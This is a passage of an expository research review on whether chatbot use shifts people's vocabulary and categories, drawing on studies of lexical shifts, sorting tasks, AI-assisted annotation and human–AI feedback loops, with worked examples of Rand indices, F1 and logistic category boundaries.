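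Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same pattern in news writing. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini completed up to 100,000 half-sentences from news articles, and Juzek compared its wording with the journalists'. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, each language's 20 most overused words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% rarer. The frequency of the overused words rose in 26 languages, most in Romanian (89%), and fell in 8, most in Persian (33%).

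Juzek calls these findings correlational. The news collection does not record which outlet a sentence came from, so a change in the mix of outlets could look like a change in language. Juzek suggests this as one possible reason for the declines, but a change in mix that can lower a word's count by a third could also explain increases. Journalists may also have used AI to write some of the text, so the study is evidence that these words are spreading in print, but not that people have adopted them into their own vocabulary.

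### Users, listeners and categories

The podcast data do not identify who used a chatbot. A host may say "meticulous" because she talks to ChatGPT every day, because she reads articles written with it, or because her guests say it. The synthetic control estimates the combined effect of everything that followed from ChatGPT's release. To illustrate second-hand spread, Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who copy their acquaintances. One source that always used the same word, and reached at most 10% of the speakers directly, made the word more common among the others too. Second-hand adoption could therefore account for some of the rise, but the simulation does not estimate how much.

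Some of the counted uses may not be adoptions, since a host who jokes that ChatGPT loves "delve" adds to the count for "delve". The researchers checked word senses, for example to keep Taylor Swift out of the count for "swift", but they did not design that check to catch jokes about AI vocabulary. Jokes are less likely to explain the count for "boast", which few people associate with ChatGPT.

Anderson and colleagues describe a study that would settle more of these questions. Researchers would follow individual speakers, record how much AI text they encounter and how they use AI, and track their word choices over time. Such a study could also measure how long the effect lasts. Podcasters are probably not consulting a chatbot during unscripted conversation, so the rise in these words looks like a carry-over from earlier exposure. But the podcast data can't show how long that carry-over lasts,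 because a speaker may have used ChatGPT that morning or not for a year, and the population had access to AI throughout.

There is also no evidence here that anyone's categories changed. People can start saying "delve" instead of "explore" without grouping things differently. Scientific vocabulary has also changed, with little sign of a change in subject matter. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 words, 796 surged after 2022 and 199 declined, but the diversity of topics mostly followed its earlier trend. The study measured diversity by how little the words and technical terms of different papers overlap. This is only weak evidence that categories stayed the same, because scientists could keep using the same terms while grouping their cases differently.

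This method is harder to apply to words that would be better evidence about categories, because people talk about different things in different years. When Yakura and colleagues looked for the clearest changes among all 3,535 words, whatever their GPT score, the steepest falls included "pandemic" and "vaccine", and the rises included "gpu" and "python". If "burnout" became more common after 2022, the cause could be chatbots, layoffs or a popular book, and comparing it with an average of words like "arc" and "dose" could not separate these causes. Synthetic control works well for "delve" partly because the word has little to do with any topic, but for the same reason its rise reveals little about how people think.

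### Marker words expire

Even as a measure of vocabulary, "delve" was useful only for a while. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in preprint abstracts in April 2024, soon after researchers identified them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", a word ChatGPT also favours but too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta argue that authors recognised the suspect words and removed them. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May, too late to have started the decline.

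But the models changed as well. When Yakura and colleagues had models rewrite preprint abstracts, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380, and GPT-4o by about 40. GPT-5 used the word less often than the human authors had. A podcaster who talked to a chatbot every day in 2026 might therefore have rarely encountered it.

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tested 17 published marker words on papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Eleven of the 17 words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but by 2026 only six were still at least twice as common as before. A marker that works in one medium can also fail in another, as "underscore" did in the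 science and technology podcasts, where it became rarer relative to its control.

The decline of "delve" is therefore poor evidence that chatbots have lost their influence on vocabulary. Speakers who avoid a word they have heard mocked may keep using many others, and a new model may overuse words that are missing from an old list. A researcher tracking the manager's vocabulary would do better to build the list from the messages the manager's assistant writes, and to rebuild it whenever the model changes.

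## Sorting and word association: measuring how concepts are organised

To find out whether the manager now groups late projects differently, rather than just using the assistant's words, a researcher has to see which projects she puts together. Markman and Makin (1998) did this with LEGO pieces in two experiments, which *The role of language in conceptual coordination* (Laskowski, 2011) describes in detail. Pairs of people first agreed on names for a set of pieces. One partner then directed the other in building a car or a spaceship. Afterwards, each person sorted the pieces into groups alone. For comparison, some people built a model without communicating, and others built nothing.

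People who had talked sorted the pieces more similarly to one another than people in either comparison group did. This held even for two people who had talked to different partners, as long as both had worked on the same kind of model. Laskowski's account of the study gives the direction of the difference but not its size, as does the account in *Novel Labels Increase Category Coherence* (Suffill, Branigan and Pickering, 2019).

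In the second experiment, each pair built three models. Some built two vehicles and then a car, others built two spaceships and then the same car, and everyone sorted only the car's pieces. People who had built the same first two models sorted the pieces more similarly than people who had built different ones. The pairs took a break of two to five days after the first model and kept their names for the pieces when they resumed. Laskowski takes this as evidence that conceptual pacts can last. But people sorted the pieces only after the final model, so the experiment shows that the names lasted through the break but not whether the categories did.

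If conversations with an AI work the same way, managers who never meet could come to sort delays in similar ways just because they have all discussed delays. To isolate the effect of the AI's categories, a researcher would need a comparison group that discusses the same delays with an assistant that classifies them differently.

### Shared words without shared groupings

In Laskowski's experiments, pairs of people tried to coordinate how they sorted a set of items. In the last experiment, their groupings became more alike only if they could see each other's groups. Seeing only the partner's labels was not enough. Their words converged under more conditions than their groupings did. Laskowski concludes that any long-term effects on categories are much weaker than the effects during the interaction.

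Even near-synonyms may have some effect, though. Laskowski describes an experiment by Malt and Sloman (2004) in which a partner working for the researchers consistently used one of two possible names for an object, such as "bucket" or "pail". The partner's choice affected which name participants later preferred, how typical they considered an object, and how similar they thought it was to their idea of the category. The effect on name preference was the largest, but participants always rated names first, so the partner's influence may have faded before they rated typicality and similarity.

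*A Thing Is What We Say It Is* (Voiklis, 2008) had people sort imaginary creatures before and after learning to predict which were nutritious and which were destructive. Some learned alone and others in pairs, with one partner describing a creature and the other judging it. Afterwards, people who had learned in pairs sorted more alike than those who had learned alone, again even when compared with people they had not worked with. But they had also learned the right answers better, and two people who know which creatures are nutritious will sort alike without having influenced each other. Homogenisation, in which people's words, ideas or categories become more alike, can therefore come from learning something true.

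### Categories in groups of up to 50

Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, studied how categories spread through groups. They made a series of 1,500 abstract shapes, each blending into the next, and recruited 1,480 people for an online game. In each round, two players saw the same three shapes. One typed a label of up to six characters for a highlighted shape, and the other tried to pick it out. Both earned ten cents if the choice was correct. Nobody saw the same shape twice, so a player who reused the label "crab" was treating different shapes as the same kind.

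Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned people to play with the same partner throughout or with changing partners from a group of 6, 8, 24 or 50. They measured the overlap between two groups' labels as the number of labels both groups used divided by the number either used. For example, two groups with six labels each, four of them shared, have an overlap of 4/8, or 50%. The overlap was 6% between separate pairs and 50% between separate groups of 50. The groups of 50 also divided the continuum in similar places, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.87), although with only 15 groups this is weaker evidence than the overlap in labels.

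Their explanation is that in a large group, several people think of "crab" independently, so players keep encountering it and it passes a tipping point. To test this, they ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% of the players were confederates trained to use rare labels. The confederates said "sumo" for shapes that earlier groups had mostly called "crab", and "sumo" became the dominant label in all six groups. A category can therefore spread even if most people wouldn't think of it first, if enough of a person's partners use it.

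An AI that describes problems the same way to thousands of users could have a similar effect. But the players were paid to match each other, so some may have typed "sumo" while still seeing a crab. They did not sort the shapes alone afterwards, which might have shown this.

### Physics problems

For the manager's case, the most useful model is a 1981 study by Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems with the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students mostly grouped problems that the same principle would solve, such as the conservation of energy, even if one involved a spring and another a slope. The two groups made about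 the same number of piles, so a researcher who only counted piles would have missed the difference.

A researcher could write workplace complaints in the same way. Two might be about overtime, one caused by a vacancy and the other by a late handover, and two more might be about a lost client, with the same two causes. If the manager sorts the complaints by result before her conversations with the assistant and by cause afterwards, she has changed what she counts as the same problem.

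Chi and colleagues compared different people rather than the same people over time, so some of the difference they found may come from which people go on to a doctorate. Physics problems can also be sorted by the principle that solves them, but complaints often have several causes, so a manager who sorts them as the assistant does may have understood them better or may have adopted its mistake.

### Scoring a change between two sortings

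In free sorting, the participant makes as many groups as she likes, on any basis. Researchers may restrict the basis, as Chi and colleagues did by asking about solutions. Either way, the result shows which pairs of items she put together and which she separated. Suppose the manager sorts six complaints before and after a month with the assistant.

| Complaint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A. "We've had two vacancies since spring." | Staffing | Staffing |
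| B. "I'm doing two people's jobs." | Staffing | Staffing |
| C. "Nobody covers for us when someone is ill." | Staffing | Staffing |
| D. "We wait days for the other team's part." | Staffing | Communication |
| E. "I heard about the new deadline from a client." | Communication | Communication |
| F. "Two of us wrote the same report." | Communication | Communication |

Six complaints make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Four pairs are together both times (AB, AC, BC and EF), and six are apart both times (AE, AF, BE, BF, CE and CF). The other five pairs, all involving D, have changed. The Rand index is the share of pairs treated the same way in both sortings:

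Rand index = (4 + 6) / 15 = 0.67

The names of the groups don't affect the index. If she had renamed "staffing" as "capacity" but kept the same complaints in it, the index would be 1.

An index of 0.67 may sound high, but two unrelated sortings also agree on many pairs. In this example, 7 of the 15 pairs are together before and 6 are together after. If the two sortings had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be (7/15 × 6/15) + (8/15 × 9/15), or about 0.51. The adjusted Rand index subtracts this chance agreement and rescales the rest:

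Adjusted index = (0.67 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.32

An index of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Moving one complaint lowered the index to 0.32, so six items are too few for a real study. With 20 complaints, moving one would lower the index much less.

### Odd ones out, ratings, associations and grids

When sorting, the manager has to put each complaint in a single group, even if she thinks D belongs partly in both. Odd-one-out choices can measure degrees of similarity. She sees three complaints at a time and picks the one that doesn't belong, which counts as judging the other two similar. Six complaints make 20 sets of three, and each pair appears in four of them. If she keeps D and E together in three of their four sets, their similarity is 0.75. But 20 complaints make 1,140 sets, so with longer lists each person can judge only a sample.

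With similarity ratings, she gives each pair of complaints a number, for example from 1 (completely different) to 9 (nearly identical). Twenty complaints require 190 ratings, which a researcher can turn into a map that places similar complaints close together. But how similar two complaints seem depends on which aspect of them she compares. A vacancy and a late handover cause similar delays but require different remedies. After a month with the assistant, she might rate them as less similar because she now thinks about remedies, even though she knew both facts before.

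*Respects for Similarity* distinguishes these direct judgements from indirect measures, such as how often people mix two things up. The manager could read the complaints and, a day later, try to recall which team made each one. If she now confuses the team that waits for handovers with the one that duplicated a report, she may be storing them as the same kind of case. She would find it harder to give the answer she thinks the researcher wants in this test than in a rating.

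In a free-association task, a participant reads a cue such as "delay" and writes the first few words that come to mind. Researchers treat words as points and associations as links between them, then count the steps from one word to another. If "delay" led to "vacancy" before the AI conversations and to "handover" after them, the network has changed. Behavioural forma mentis networks also record whether the person finds each word positive, negative or neutral, which can reveal that two people who both link "delay" to "handover" feel differently about handovers. Associations reflect salience more than category boundaries, because a word can come to mind quickly without the person putting the two things in the same group.

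The choice of association task affects the result. In *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge*, Haim, Haim and colleagues (2026) gave 518 people, mostly students, in four countries several verbal tasks, including listing words, forming chains of sentences, free association and writing a text. The networks from different tasks contained different information, so a researcher who used only one task could miss a change that another would detect. Haim and colleagues also had a small language model simulate participants. The networks of more and less creative people differed in structure, but those of their simulated counterparts were nearly identical. Simulated participants would therefore be a poor substitute for a human comparison group, since they would probably make ordinary differences between people look too small.

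The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955, lets participants choose their own terms. The researcher shows the manager three late projects and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. She might answer "too few people" as opposed to "enough people", which becomes one row of the grid. Further sets of three produce more rows, and she then rates every project on every row. The researcher can then calculate the correlations between rows. If the correlation between "too few people" and "late handovers" fell from 0.8 before the conversations to 0.1 after, she has started to separate two problems that she used to see as going together. When repeating the test, the researcher should keep the original rows and let her add new ones. Otherwise there would be no common rows to compare, and a new distinction learned from the assistant would be hard to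 tell from one she had not mentioned before.

### Ordinary variation between two sittings

None of these experiments measured people before and after conversations with an AI, and none of the chatbot experiments described earlier had people sort cases freely or complete an association task or a grid. Riedl and colleagues came closest, with a before-and-after comparison of how similar people's written strategies were, and found no clear change. A first study with sorting would therefore have to establish how much people's groupings vary without AI conversations.

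The way people sort things can vary a lot without any change in what they know. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) describe a test by Murphy (2001) with nine pictures that people could sort into vehicles, professions and locations, or into travel by plane, boat and car. Most people sorted by type of travel, but both ways make sense. Someone who sorted one way on Monday and the other way on Friday would have a Rand index of only 0.5, lower than the 0.625 expected by chance, although she could have seen both groupings all along. Asking participants to sort the same cases a second way, if they can, would help to distinguish people who have formed a new category from those who now prefer a different one they already had.

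Instructions also affect how people sort. Suffill and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 200 people, who sorted pictures of mountains into two groups. Half of them were given nonsense labels for the groups, such as "rah" and "jib". The labels made people's sortings more alike only in the experiment where they were told to sort in a way that would also make sense to another person. If the manager believes after a month that she is sorting for the assistant, or for a researcher who knows what it told her, she may sort differently for that reason alone.

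The size of the label effect is uncertain. Suffill and colleagues describe their scores as the share of picture pairs that two people treated alike, and estimate the effect at about 5.5 of 276 pairs. But any two ways of splitting 24 pictures into two groups agree on at least 132 of the 276 pairs, which would be a score of 0.48, and the published averages are all 0.30 or lower. The scores must therefore be on a different scale, so the conversion into pairs is doubtful.

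In the mountain experiments, people decided for themselves what "rah" meant, whereas an assistant applies its labels to particular cases. An experiment by Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan comes closer to this. People heard nonsense labels while matching unfamiliar shapes of two kinds. When they later sorted the shapes, they separated the two kinds more sharply, and agreed more with one another, than people who had matched the shapes without labels.

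Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two sittings when nothing relevant has happened in between. Suppose 200 managers sort the same 20 complaints twice, a month apart, and 100 of them, chosen at random, use the assistant during that month. If the adjusted index between the two sittings averages 0.70 without the assistant and 0.55 with it, the assistant group falls 0.45 short of perfect agreement. The other group falls 0.30 short without using the assistant, so the assistant accounts for only the remaining 0.15. The interval must be the same for both groups, because people remember their earlier piles better after a day than after a month.

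To study a single manager, the researcher could ask her to sort the concepts twice, a month apart, before she gets the assistant, and once more a month after she gets it. If the last two sortings differ much more than the first two, the way she organises the concepts has probably changed, though with one person the cause could be a new job or a bad quarter rather than the assistant.

A lower index would still not show that the managers had moved towards the assistant, since they might only have become less certain. To check the direction, the researcher can have the assistant sort the same complaints and compare each manager's sortings with its own. If the assistant groups A, B and C together and D, E and F together, the Rand index between the manager in the example and the assistant rose from 0.67 to 1. The comparison group may also move in that direction, for example because sorting twice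 makes people think harder about causes, so the researcher would subtract that group's average movement. This method also works if the second sitting uses new complaints, which prevents managers from repeating groupings they remember. Some managers would then need to get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is easier to sort the assistant's way.

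## Policy experts and crowd workers labelling text with AI suggestions

Annotators sort texts by attaching labels to them, so their labels show where they draw the boundaries of their categories. Many annotators now see labels suggested by an AI as they work, so researchers can compare how people categorise texts with and without these suggestions.

### Four experts and eight interviews

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse eight interviews with people who shape AI policy in India. In the first stage, the experts listed the topics they found in four of the interviews. Two experts worked without AI. The other two had a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had drawn up from the same interviews, along with transcripts marked with its topics.

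Each pair then merged its lists, ending up with 27 topics without the AI and 12 with it. Part of this gap arose during the merging. The experts without the AI had found 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and they kept all 27 distinct topics. The experts with the AI had found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, so they could have kept 20. Choi and colleagues report that this pair mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own.

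All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list had no equivalent for five of them: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues describe these five as rare but important, but civil society advocacy was not especially rare. Its coverage in the first four interviews was 16.4%, compared with 6.0% or less for each of the others. The experts firmly defended keeping policing and surveillance. An annotator who had only GPT-4's list would have had no policing and surveillance category for a passage about police cameras, and might have put it in a broader one.

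In the second stage, each expert used the final list to label the paragraphs of two more interviews, one with GPT-4's suggested labels in view and one without. Precision, the share of GPT-4's labels that the expert also gave, averaged 71.4% with suggestions and 44.0% without. Recall, the share of the expert's labels that GPT-4 also gave, was 79.5% with suggestions and 57.7% without.

The results for each expert are less uniform. The table shows agreement with GPT-4 as Cohen's kappa, which, like the adjusted Rand index, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It omits the speed of expert 4, who was interrupted.

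| Expert | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions | Words per minute without | Words per minute with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | – | – |

Experts 2 and 4 account for most of the average rise, while expert 3 barely changed. The experts also labelled different interviews with and without suggestions, so an easy interview could have raised anyone's agreement. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their test treated 176 paragraphs as separate observations when they came from only four people. If the suggestions made no difference and each expert's agreement was equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in 16. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the small numbers make the study less statistically robust. The results justify a larger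 experiment but are a poor basis for estimating how strongly suggestions influence experts.

### 410 crowd workers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 410 paid online workers and over 7,000 annotations. Most of the workers labelled quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels that community workers had written. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlighting on the answer options. Five workers labelled each of the 200 quotes under each condition.

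A majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the form. All five workers chose 8% without suggestions and 38% when the options were already highlighted. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller effect, with a majority choosing 65% of them.

The suggestions also changed which motives seemed common. Workers without suggestions applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. Workers who saw the plain text suggestions applied it to 19, the same number as for "getting back to normal". The two sets of labels could lead a health department to opposite conclusions about whether evidence matters to people deciding on a vaccine. It is unclear which set is more accurate. The label covers any quote that mentions considering data, research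 or evidence, and untrained workers may have overlooked some.

Workers who were told that the tags came from AI rated them about as helpful and accurate as other workers did, and the overlap with GPT-4 stayed within the same range. Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI may therefore do little to protect their own categories.

Workers with suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident in their answers, by small to medium amounts. But workers failed 11.6% of the check questions hidden among the quotes, with no significant difference between conditions. Schroeder and colleagues chose check questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so these could detect a serious misunderstanding but not a subtle change in what a label meant to someone.

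### News items judged before and after

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had the same people judge each text twice, whereas the experiment on vaccine quotes compared different people. Each of 124 participants read three short news items, classified them as left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After each first answer, they saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, either one sentence or three points long, and answered again.

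Agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72%. Participants changed 51 of their 372 answers, 42 of them to GPT-4o's label. When participants initially disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases after a detailed explanation and in 10 of 68 after a brief one. GPT-4o produced the two kinds of explanation in separate requests, and its labels differed between them for 8 of the 60 articles. Participants still switched more often after detailed explanations when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

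Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 after participants saw GPT-4o's label. The rise was almost the same whether or not the label matched the publisher's usual political leaning, which Wang and colleagues used as a reference. Participants' own answers matched that reference about as often after seeing the label as before. Rereading a text can also make people surer of what they think about it, and no group reread the items without the AI, so the AI may not have caused all of the increase.

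### Three readings of an accepted label

An annotator who accepts the suggested label "basing decisions on data" may be saving effort, may have become convinced that the label fits this quote, or may have learned a new way of grouping quotes.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people reject fewer AI suggestions when rejecting them takes more effort. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors into some of them. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, whether the figures were right or wrong, but the effect was weak. Saving effort is a less convincing explanation of the vaccine labels, because workers who saw suggestions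 as text still had to tick every box themselves and spent no less time on each quote than workers without suggestions.

In the news experiment, keeping the first answer would have taken less effort, so participants who switched had probably become convinced that the label fitted, especially as more of them switched after a longer explanation. One wrote, "Now that I see its perspective, the reasoning makes sense." Others may have assumed that the AI knew better, without seeing the article differently. Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures, so trust in the source may matter as well as how well the label fits.

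Someone who has learned the category would use it on texts the AI has never labelled. Suppose a worker at first applies "basing decisions on data" only to people who read medical studies. After labelling twenty quotes with AI suggestions, she also applies it to a man who decided after counting how many of his neighbours had fallen ill. If a week later, without suggestions, she applies it to a woman who compared local infection rates, she has probably broadened the category. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

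| What happened | With suggestions visible | Same texts later, without them | New texts later, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saved effort | AI's labels | Her earlier labels | Her earlier way of labelling |
| The AI convinced her about particular texts | AI's labels | AI's labels | Her earlier way of labelling |
| She learned the category | AI's labels | AI's labels | AI's way of labelling |

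The first column of predictions is the same in every row, so labels given while suggestions are visible cannot show which explanation is right, however many people provide them. The predictions differ only in the later columns, and even there, someone may remember the label for a text they have seen before without still thinking it is correct. The comparison group would label the texts without suggestions both times.

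None of the three annotation experiments with language models was designed to test whether suggestions have a lasting effect, but the order of tasks in the study of policy experts provides weak evidence. Experts 3 and 4 labelled one interview with suggestions and then another without them, while experts 1 and 2 did the unaided interview first. Without suggestions, average agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 for experts 3 and 4 and 0.43 for experts 1 and 2, which is no sign of a lasting effect. However, this compares two people with two others on different interviews, and experts 1 and 2 had already worked with GPT-4's topic list in the first stage. A lasting effect remains possible, particularly since experiments with medical images have found errors that persisted after the AI's help ended.

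### Scoring a model with labels it suggested

Researchers often use people's labels as the correct answers when they test a model. If the people saw the model's suggestions, the test becomes circular. A common score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives a label to 20 quotes. People working alone give the same label to 10 quotes, 6 of which are among the model's 20. Precision is 6/20, or 0.3, recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and F1 is 0.4. Now suppose people see the model's suggestions and accept 10 more of them, so that they label 20 quotes, 16 of which match the model's. Precision and recall are both 16/20, and F1 doubles to 0.8 although the model's labels haven't changed.

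Schroeder and colleagues found an increase nearly as large. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. For "health education and support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. They suggest that a model's concept for a label may differ from people's. If workers adopt the model's concept, the same label covers different quotes, and the higher F1 makes this change look like an improvement in accuracy.

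*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found the same problem with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. One parser scored 82.3% against analyses that people had made from scratch and others had reviewed. It scored 89.2% when people had made the analyses by correcting its own output, and 84.4% when they had corrected a different parser's output. Using a different parser for the suggestions therefore reduced the inflation in the score but did not remove it.

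Other annotators then compared the conflicting analyses without knowing where they came from. They preferred the ones people had made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. So the reviewers had approved some analyses that seemed worse to someone who could see an alternative. This makes it unlikely that people accept suggestions only because the suggestions are better than their own analyses would have been.

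Agreement between annotators is also misleading when they have all seen the same suggestions. Five workers who follow GPT-4 will agree with each other even if none of them would have chosen the label alone, so researchers can't treat their agreement as a sign that the category is clear, as they usually would. In research on users' categories, coders who classify a manager's written reasons with help from the assistant she uses may also shift towards its categories, making her reasons look closer to the assistant's than they are.

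### No better problem definitions for designers

A person who adopts an AI's categories might benefit if those categories are better than her own. A manager who starts to see a communication problem instead of a staffing problem has reframed her difficulty, as designers do deliberately. In a well-known example, office workers complain that a lift is slow. A designer who treats the problem as boredom while waiting can improve the waiting area instead of the motor.

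In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o helps people reframe problems. They gave 280 people with design experience one of three everyday problems, such as how a growing office can keep its tradition of eating lunch together. Some participants worked without AI. Others generated new problem definitions at the press of a button, went through a structured nine-step process with the model, or chatted with it freely. Fifteen designers who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated the definitions without knowing how participants had produced them. Definitions from the AI groups were not significantly more novel or useful than those from the group without AI.

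The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one. Shin and colleagues also excluded people who had access to the AI but did not use it, which may have made the groups less comparable. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better. Even so, participants rated the AI as helpful although their definitions were no better with it. This counts against assuming that an AI's way of defining a problem is an improvement just because people accept it.

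Shin and colleagues also conclude that AI widened the gap between experts and novices. Among participants who used AI, those who had done well on the quiz produced definitions that were 12.5% more novel than the others', while the group without AI showed no significant gap. But the group without AI included only 18 experts, so the study could have missed a similar gap there. Novices may be more likely to accept a suggested definition unchanged, much as the physics undergraduates grouped problems by the objects mentioned in them. To find out, researchers would have to trace which parts of each definition came from the AI, and then have the same people define a new problem without it.

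## Judging faces and medical images after repeated exposure to a biased AI

An annotator who gives the AI's label while it is on the screen may only be copying it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ruled out copying by having people answer before they saw the AI's answer. On each trial, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that blended gradually from sad to happy, so the researchers knew the right answer, which was "more sad" for exactly half of the sets.

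First, 50 people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. People's answers were only 63% accurate, so the network could learn less from the faces and improved its predictions by favouring the more common answer.

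Another 50 people did 150 trials alone and then 300 with this AI. In each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. Their first answers are the more important measure, because they gave them before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the AI, their first answer was "more sad" in 50.7% of the first 50 trials and 61.4% of the last 50.

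### Human partners and other tasks

People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not drift. They answered "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% when judging alone. But the human answers were less biased than the AI's, with about 55% "more sad", so we can't tell from this comparison whether people trust an AI more. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels for two further groups. People who believed the AI's answers came from a person went from 50.5% to 55.3%, a smaller rise than when people knew the source. People who believed human answers came from an AI went from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the answers and people's beliefs about their source seem to affect the drift.

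In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points raised their own estimates by 5 points on average, and the effect grew over five blocks of trials. An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. People who had used both told Glickman and Sharot that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had shifted their judgements equally. Asking users whether an AI has changed how they see things is therefore unlikely to detect the change.

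Participants in the face and dot tasks kept seeing the AI's answers until the end, so neither experiment tested for carry-over. A third experiment tested for short-term carry-over using images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% of the time afterwards. A group that instead saw abstract patterns showed no increase. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last.

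### Finding the boundary

The rise to 61% has two possible explanations. People may have moved their category boundary, so that sets of faces near the middle now looked sad to them. Or they may have learned that "more sad" was usually the AI's answer and given it more often regardless of what they saw, perhaps to earn the bonus that Glickman and Sharot paid for good performance. Researchers cannot tell these apart from an overall percentage, but they can by plotting how often people apply the category at each point of a graded series.

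For the manager, a researcher could write descriptions of projects that were each ten days late. In every description, late handovers account for some of the days and vacancies for the rest. If x is the number of days lost to late handovers, the logistic curve gives the probability that she calls the delay a communication problem:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Her category boundary is the midpoint m, where P is 50%. The steepness k measures how sharply she separates the two categories. Suppose k is 1 and her midpoint moves from 6 days to 4 after a month with the assistant. The last column of the table shows a different change, in which her boundary stays at 6 days but she says "communication problem" for a third of the delays she would otherwise have called staffing problems.

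| Days lost to late handovers | Before | After, boundary moved to 4 | After, new habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 36% |
| 5 | 27% | 73% | 51% |
| 7 | 73% | 95% | 82% |
| 9 | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Both changes raise the average from 40% to 60%. When the boundary moves, the answers change most in the middle of the series and hardly at all at the ends. The habit changes them most where the case for "staffing problem" is clearest. A researcher using only ambiguous cases would miss this difference, so the series has to include clear ones too.

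Researchers estimate the midpoint from real answers using logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), as the straight line kx − km, where k is the slope and m is the midpoint. If the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −6, the midpoint is 6 / 1, or 6 days. Each person needs their own curve, because averaging people whose boundaries differ produces a shallow curve that may describe none of them.

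Moving a boundary also differs from getting better at telling cases apart, and only the latter would make the curve steeper. *Feedback training induces a bias for detecting happiness or fear* describes training without AI, in which feedback on graded series of faces encouraged people to see either happiness or fear. People trained to see fear later saw it more often in a different task, including in faces that did not show it, but they were no better at telling fearful faces from others.

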